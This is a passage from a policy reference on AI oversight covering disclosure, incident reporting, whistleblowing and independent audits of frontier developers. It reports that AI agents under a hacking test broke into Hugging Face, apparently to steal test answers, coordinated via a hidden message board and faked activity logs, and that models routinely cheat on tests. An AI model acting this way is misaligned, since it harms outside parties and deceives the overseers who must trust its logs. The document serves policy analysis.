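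Heart surgery shows how a published measure can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York began to publish death rates for bypass operations, first by hospital and then by surgeon, and Pennsylvania did much the same. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate for these operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) reported less favorable results in *Is More Information Better?* They used the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare these two states with the rest of the country. They looked at everyone who had a heart attack, as well as those who had surgery, to see whether surgeons were choosing different patients.

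Surgeons in the two states responded to the report cards by choosing healthier patients. Bypass patients there became roughly 4 to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients as a group did not. Some of the change was useful, because very ill patients more often ended up at hospitals suited to treating them. Overall, though, the sickest patients had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks, and care cost more. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in their first few years.

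Surgeons had a clear incentive to do this. For a surgeon who operates on 100 people a year, one more death can raise the published death rate from 3% to 4%. The official adjustment for illness covers only what is recorded on the forms, and a surgeon who examines a patient can see more than that. Turning away a patient who looks sicker than the recorded information would indicate will improve the surgeon's published rate. Published rates can therefore improve while patients as a group do worse.

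### When disclosure changes conduct

AI developers can choose how their models are tested, and that choice can determine whether a model appears to reach a safety threshold. Suppose a framework calls for extra safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of hacking problems. The model solves 40% when testers give it one attempt at each problem, and 70% when they allow ten. A determined attacker would use all ten attempts. The company could still publish only the 40% figure without lying, and few readers would know to ask how many attempts the model was given.

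A company can also avoid a bad result by running fewer tests, much as a surgeon can by refusing a risky patient. California requires developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so a developer that assesses fewer dangers has less to publish. A rule would be harder to game if it named the dangers that every developer must test for and required developers to state how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. But a fixed test goes out of date within months, which was the reason for letting companies write their own frameworks. New York's regulator could handle this better than a statute can by revising the list every year.

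A diner who sees a C hygiene grade on a restaurant's door can eat elsewhere, but a person whose hospital may suffer an AI-assisted attack is usually not the developer's customer and has no business to withdraw. Even business customers mostly want a model that works for them, and may prefer one with fewer safeguards if the safeguards refuse legitimate requests.

The readers who matter for catastrophic risks are mostly specialists and officials. Unlike ordinary readers, they can understand a long technical report, but they need time and money to do it. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and leaves open how detailed frameworks should be. California could ask for both the detail that helps specialists and a short grade, which would suit the public better, but someone would have to decide who awards the grade.

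The miners' example is encouraging because the safety records contained citations written by federal inspectors. In California and New York, by contrast, the AI developer writes the framework, picks the tests, runs them and summarises the results. Once a model is on sale, competitors, researchers and journalists can check some of this by testing the model themselves. They cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. In that case, the only outside reader is an official who has a confidential summary written by the company.

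## Reporting incidents and protecting insiders who speak up

An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Its purpose is to alert officials quickly. California's emergency officials receive a summary of the risks from a company's internal models every few months, but they need to hear much sooner if one of those models breaks into another company's computers.

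The designers of a reporting system must decide what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast. They must also decide what stays confidential and who gets to learn from the reports. Each choice involves a trade-off. A broad definition catches early warnings but may overwhelm officials with trivial reports. A short deadline lets officials act while the danger lasts, but the company will have to report before it has finished investigating. Confidentiality makes companies franker but can prevent others from learning how to avoid the same mistake.

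### Definitions and deadlines

The California Legislature requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this injures or kills a person.
- A catastrophic risk, in the law's narrow sense, results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills a person.
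- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under this definition, if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to report it until someone was hurt.

New York's amended RAISE Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies the definition but sets a much shorter deadline. The European Union covers more kinds of harm and varies the deadline by harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines come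 from the voluntary code of practice. The AI Act itself requires a report "without undue delay".

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Injury or death from misused weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
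| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Start of duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell whichever authority can respond, such as the police. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation.

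California's form requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. The European code requires the company to report the chain of events, the victims, the evidence and its response. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes the root cause and any related pattern of near misses.

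California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, although officials may share them with other parts of government. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) will publish an anonymized summary each year from January 2027, and New York's regulator will do so from 2028. It will be hard to make these summaries both anonymous and useful because, with so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which company a detailed description refers to. In California, members of the public can also report incidents through the Cal OES web portal that developers use, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer to report.

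### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, but it did not know whose agents they were. It also informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

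OpenAI did not know either. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July OpenAI traced some suspicious activity in its own network to its hacking tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

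About a month before the alert of 27 June, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission and leave each other messages on an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the June alert to the same message board and let the test continue. A legal deadline would not have helped at that point, because nobody had recognised the events as an incident. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since changed its internal procedure so that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

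It is doubtful that California's law required a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with each part of the law's definition of a reportable incident. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might equally have just used every available means to finish the task. They considered a materially higher catastrophic risk the hardest part of the definition to establish, because the attack did limited damage.

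California's AI law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing for hacking.

On 10 August a state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month the evaluation nonprofit METR and the research group Redwood Research published an outside investigation, which found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding strengthens the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI, but the condition about catastrophic risk is still an obstacle, and no court has ruled on the question.

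The European duty fits the case better, because OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that before 2 August the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. It is also unclear how far the duty extends to the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI has said it communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

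If the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI understood what had happened, a report would have been due by 23 July under New York's rules, 25 July under the code and 4 August under California's rules. OpenAI's public statement came before all three deadlines. If the clock started on 27 June, all three would have passed before Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI probably did not yet know enough in June for any of these rules to require a report, so a broader definition would have mattered more than a shorter deadline.

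Because OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, it could decide what outsiders examined. METR and Redwood looked at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI still told the public much more than California's form would have required. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests, which they might not have done without the publicity around Hugging Face.

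Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including failures in unreleased models that have not yet hurt anyone. A company could send a brief notice at once and a full report after containing the problem. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

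It is hard to decide which incidents should be reported. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and officials would learn little from a separate report on each attempt. A simple rule would be to report any case in which an AI system enters somebody else's computers without permission. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring anyone to decide whether an agent meant to deceive. It would miss the agents' behaviour in May, which, as far as the staff who saw it knew, had not yet harmed an outsider. Aviation has a separate system for reporting such warnings.

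### How pilots report near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

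The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the name and other identifying details, and send the reporter back the part of the form with the name on it, stamped with the date. They send urgent warnings to the FAA and others who can fix the hazard, and put many of the anonymized reports in a public database. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

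The stamped slip matters if the FAA learns of a violation some other way. A pilot who can show they reported it within ten days will usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. This protection applies only if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally and had no other violation in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

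NASA has received more than two million reports, and about 100,000 arrive in a typical recent year. These reports are useful for finding hazards but not for measuring how common they are, because people choose what to report, and a pilot who has broken a rule has an extra reason to report it.

Flying has become far safer since the system began. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the worldwide risk of dying on an airline flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Nobody can say how much of this 39-fold improvement came from reporting, because airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators and devices that warn pilots of other aircraft. Around the time of the Dulles crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install alarms that sound when an aircraft is too close to the ground.

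As a rough comparison, private pilots in the United States can file the same reports as airline pilots and get the same immunity, but their fatal accident rate per hour flown has only about halved since the mid-1970s. Reporting alone does not produce an airline's safety record. It may have helped airlines more than private pilots, because airlines have the staff and money to act on what the reports reveal.

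A similar system for AI would let an engineer who saw agents evade a restriction report it to a body that cannot fine the company. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because hundreds of thousands of people can report to NASA, while perhaps a dozen know about a particular test at an AI company. The body might have to publish general lessons and share the details only with safety staff at other developers.

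### Learning from reports and punishing those responsible

In aviation, the promise of leniency covers only honest mistakes that did not cause an accident. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, and if NASA receives a report about an accident or a crime, it passes the report on without removing the names.

American AI laws rely on companies to report incidents but give them no immunity for doing so. New York's regulator must consider passing incident reports to the state's attorney general. A report that helps victims sue could cost a developer far more than California's penalty for failing to file it, so when it is unclear whether an event must be reported, the company's lawyers have a reason to conclude that it need not be. OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings in August 2026, and California sued the company in November. Even if the account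 did not prompt the lawsuit, the lawsuit could make other companies less willing to publish similar accounts.

Companies should not get the same immunity as pilots, though. A careless pilot may die in a crash, so pilots have a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of punishment. An AI company can profit from skipping a precaution while other people bear the risk. If reporting an incident protected the company from every penalty, it could skip the precaution, report the incident and keep the profit.

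One compromise is to bar prosecutors and victims from using an incident report as evidence, but let them bring cases based on other evidence. American law already bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident in a suit for damages. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

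### Employees as a source of warnings

A company will not report an incident that its managers miss or want to hide, but its employees may know about it. The best evidence on how often insiders reveal wrongdoing comes from research on corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of the cases, compared with 13% each for the media and industry regulators, 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets.

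In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said that after speaking up they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Financial rewards made employees more likely to come forward. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, which matters most in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries.

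These figures cover only detected frauds. AI dangers may also be harder to report, because a fraud usually leaves false accounts behind, while an engineer worried about a model may have only a few odd logs and a prediction that others dispute.

OpenAI's former exit agreements show how a company can discourage such warnings. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Within a week of the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat, but Vox then published company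 documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back shares.

Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop "covered employees" from reporting certain dangers or retaliate against them for doing so. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The protection does not cover reports to journalists.

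Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses. This gives the board a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) that American companies that received more reports through such channels later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Well-run companies may get more reports because their employees trust them, so the channels may not explain the whole difference.

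If a covered employee sues, they need only show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished them anyway. A judge can also order temporary protection while the case continues.

The main gap is that the definition of a covered employee includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes outside contractors, as well as a programmer who happens to discover a danger. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, so the programmer could safely report a breach of the company's safety framework. They would have less protection for reporting something dangerous but legal. Even a covered employee who had seen OpenAI's agents on the internet in May 2026 might have struggled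 to show a substantial danger of catastrophe.

New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, an existing whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

The main federal proposal in the United States is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the AI industry who report a danger to public safety, even if the danger broke no law. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court. If the bill has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

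SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The evidence from health care suggests that a reward would help, but a share of California's penalties would not be worth much. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers up to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation would bring a whistleblower $300,000, probably less than many engineers at leading AI companies would forfeit in unvested shares if they lost their jobs.

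## Independent audits

In an independent audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices. An audit is a planned search for problems, whereas incident reports and whistleblowers mostly reveal problems that have already happened.

Independent audits are needed even when companies publish their safety results, because some of the evidence has to stay secret. Suppose a company reports that its filters block 99% of requests for help in making a nerve agent. To check the figure, a reader would need the test questions, the design of the filters and the requests that got through, but anyone who had those could use them to get past the filters. Even then, the reader would have to trust that the company ran the test as described and didn't leave out its worst results. An auditor can examine the evidence and how the test was run in confidence, then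 report publicly whether the figure is accurate.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues described how such audits could work. Some of them work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain business if audits became common. They surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. Companies sometimes did not name the evaluators they used, and few evaluators looked at anything except the model.

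### How an audit works

The auditor and the company first agree on what the audit will cover. If the scope is too narrow, the audit can mislead even when every finding is true. For example, it might find good safeguards on a company's public chatbot but miss that the company's own engineers use a version with none. It might also find that the service customers log in to is secure without covering the server that stores the model weights, which a thief would target. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions, even when most of the work concerns one model.

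The auditor then needs more access than a customer has, because the company's filters hide what the model can do if someone gets round them. Auditors should be able to switch the filters off, compare several versions of the model and, in a deeper audit, read training logs, incident records and notes of meetings. Companies worry that their secrets will leak, but they can make auditors work on company premises or on monitored laptops, and they can split the most sensitive material between auditors so that nobody sees all of it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, would let companies restrict note-taking and copying during a yearly audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it.

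In the testing stage, auditors run their own tests and repeat some of the company's. They should write down in advance what result would count as a pass, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. The company should not see the test questions, since it could train the model on the answers. Auditors also have to confirm that the model they are testing is the one that customers use.

Interviews help show whether people follow the written rules. If a safety framework requires the head of safety to approve every release, the files may contain a signature for each one, but the auditor may learn only by asking that the last three signatures came an hour before launch. Similarly, attendance lists from NASA's meetings about the foam would not have shown that the safety staff stayed passive.

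The company can reply to the draft findings. It may correct a factual error or produce a document the auditor missed, but it may also press for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues want the record to include the company's objections and the auditor's answers. Under the House bill's stricter procedure for the largest companies, the auditor would have to send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain in writing how it will carry out the recommendations, and the auditor would have seven more days to say whether the company's plan is enough.

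Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

An audit of an AI company goes out of date quickly, because a developer can change a model's tools or filters in an afternoon. Each conclusion should therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its filter settings, and lapse when one of them changes. There is no agreement yet on how big a change requires a new audit. An auditor could review the company's management once or twice a year and each major release when it comes out, and monitoring software could detect changes between reviews.

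### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a three-year investigation can both end with "we found no serious problems", but they justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers know which kind of audit was done. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss |
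|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper technical access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training; skilled fraud |
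| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; all relevant staff and records; continuous monitoring | The company has no undeclared major training runs or deployments | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus inspections at short notice, tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips | The company is complying, even if it has been trying hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

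At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they cannot test directly. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, which is enough to catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers, and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first level 1 audits.

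The leading AI companies probably care more about delays and about showing their secrets to outsiders than about the price of an audit. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spends on computing.

The top two levels are not yet feasible, because they require auditors to establish that nothing is missing. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and its auditors can account for 99% of the chips' working time. The remaining 1% could hide the work of 5,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier in this reference, 5,000 chips could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in under eight months. Some important actions leave an even smaller trace, such as switching off a filter or copying a model's weights onto a portable drive.

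Cryptography may eventually help auditors. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a fact about a computation, such as that it trained a model on the data it declared, without revealing anything else. These proofs are still too slow to use on the largest models. Engineers have also tested software that lets an outsider examine a model without seeing its weights, while the company can't see the outsider's questions. They have tested it only on small models that no customer uses.

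In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. A cheaper way to get partway to level 3 is to place outside evaluators inside the company for long periods.

### Audit laws in the United States

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the yearly audit requirement starts in January 2028. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Carahsoft's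 *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by a company that sells technology to governments, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and that the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

The audit under Illinois SB 315 checks only whether a company kept its promises, however weak they are. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the law as a shift from documenting safeguards to proving that they work.

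California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 in 2025, but has since moved to regulate auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Virginia legislators have considered the same kind of organisation in HB 797.

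The federal FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. The first, like the one in Illinois, would apply to any frontier developer that over the previous three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The second would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. They would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

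This goes further than the state laws, but it would be very hard to apply. An auditor might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and two competent auditors could easily disagree. The bill itself sets no penalty for a company that rejects its auditor's advice, as long as the company says so honestly and on time. Later regulations could require companies to act, however. If an auditor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

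The July bill is narrower than the June draft it came from. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would have required all large frontier developers to be assessed twice a year by licensed auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the draft's revenue threshold at $500 million, a tenth of the July bill's.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with other members of both parties. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond referral to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Like the whistleblower bill described earlier, the FRONTIER Act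 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The most disputed part of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules for AI developers on catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what it targets. The sponsors want one national standard, to avoid what Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* calls "a patchwork of state regulations". When the June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some conservatives oppose overriding state laws at all. The Washington Examiner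 quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling the idea a "non-starter".

One national audit would save companies from preparing similar documents for several states. It would also cover developers that avoid the states with strict laws. But a weak federal rule would be hard to improve, because the bill would stop states from building on each other's laws, as Illinois did when it added audits to what California and New York already required.

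OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The support is useful, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI wants strict audits, because the company already faces an audit in Illinois and has a good commercial reason to prefer one national rule.

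### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In both Illinois and the House bill, the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since the 1990s, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could switch to another the next year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these rules for some plants, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

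The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. Each plant in the new system got a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover careful measurement. Independent engineers then remeasured the same chimneys at a random sample of plants, which the researchers called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

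Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The difference held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it wasn't because the new system attracted more honest people.

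Emissions from the plants under the new system also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to being cleaner than about 58% of the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

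The study is unusually strong evidence because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. But they changed several things at once, so they could not say how much each one mattered. The back-checks alone might have been enough, or they might have achieved little if plants could still dismiss an honest auditor.

Smoke is also easier to measure than AI risk. Two engineers who put the same instrument in the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests that someone lied. Two skilled teams that test the same model for hacking ability may get different results because one is better at getting the model to perform. A back-check on an AI audit would therefore be more likely to catch an auditor who invented a result than one who made little effort. In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution partly because a regulator read them and could shut a plant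 down.

### Enron and the oversight of auditors

American accountants learned a similar lesson from Enron, an energy company that had hidden much of its debt and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world and had approved Enron's accounts year after year. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

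Some people at Andersen saw the danger. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and in March the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

At the time, the accounting profession mostly policed itself, and the large firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte had just reviewed Andersen, which announced a clean result weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

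The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects firms that audit public companies, and can fine or ban them. A levy on public companies provides most of its funding. The act also bars auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It puts a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, so that managers no longer choose who checks their work.

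Inspections appear to make auditors stricter. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

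Even with an overseer, many audits are poor. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the PCAOB found at least one serious failure to gather enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits for their higher risk. Still, these were audits of company accounts, where the profession has had more than a century to work out its methods.

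Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors. It would be a nonprofit that could pay staff more than a government agency can and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A government would approve its standards. To keep either the industry or a single government from controlling it, they want most of its board, or at least a large part, to come from elsewhere, and several governments could appoint members.

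### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The House bill bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits making payment for a yearly audit depend on its result. These rules are sensible, but an auditor may still want to please the developer to win next year's contract. Accounting bodies start to worry when a firm gets more than about 10 or 15% of its fees from one client. If an auditor worked only for five frontier developers of similar size, each would provide about 20%. The auditor could reduce that share by taking on other kinds of clients, but it would then have less time to build expertise in frontier AI.

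The results from Gujarat suggest that someone other than the company should assign the auditor and set the fee. A regulator might keep a list of licensed auditors, draw one at random for each developer, and pay them from a levy on all developers. Companies would object, with some reason, to giving their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not pick. The regulator could let each company reject one auditor, or exclude auditors who also work for a close rival.

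A similar idea failed in American finance after the 2008 crash. Banks had paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments, and many top grades turned out to be badly wrong. In 2010 the Senate voted for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign agencies to issuers. Congress replaced it with a requirement to study the problem, and issuers mostly still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Independent assignment will probably be easier to set up for AI before auditors come to depend on the existing arrangement.

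Insurers could also fund audits, because an insurer that would have to pay for the damage wants to know how risky a developer is. However, no insurer could pay for a catastrophe, and some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Governments could require an audit before they buy an AI system for a hospital or an army, but this would not affect developers that don't sell to them.

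Back-checks are the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, because they work even if companies still choose their auditors. The House bill would already allow them, since the official in charge could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, including to reproduce an earlier finding. If that official picked some audits at random and gave them to a different firm, every auditor would have to assume that another firm might repeat its tests. At $1 million each, ten such checks a year would cost the industry very little.

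Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress on alternatives to company-paid audits by the end of 2026. California has at least set standards for auditors' independence. Illinois lets companies choose their auditors, as the House bill would.

### A shortage of auditors and standards

There may not be enough good auditors. A team needs people who understand AI models, computer security, biology and company management, and many of the best candidates already work for developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. They also suggest training university researchers, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

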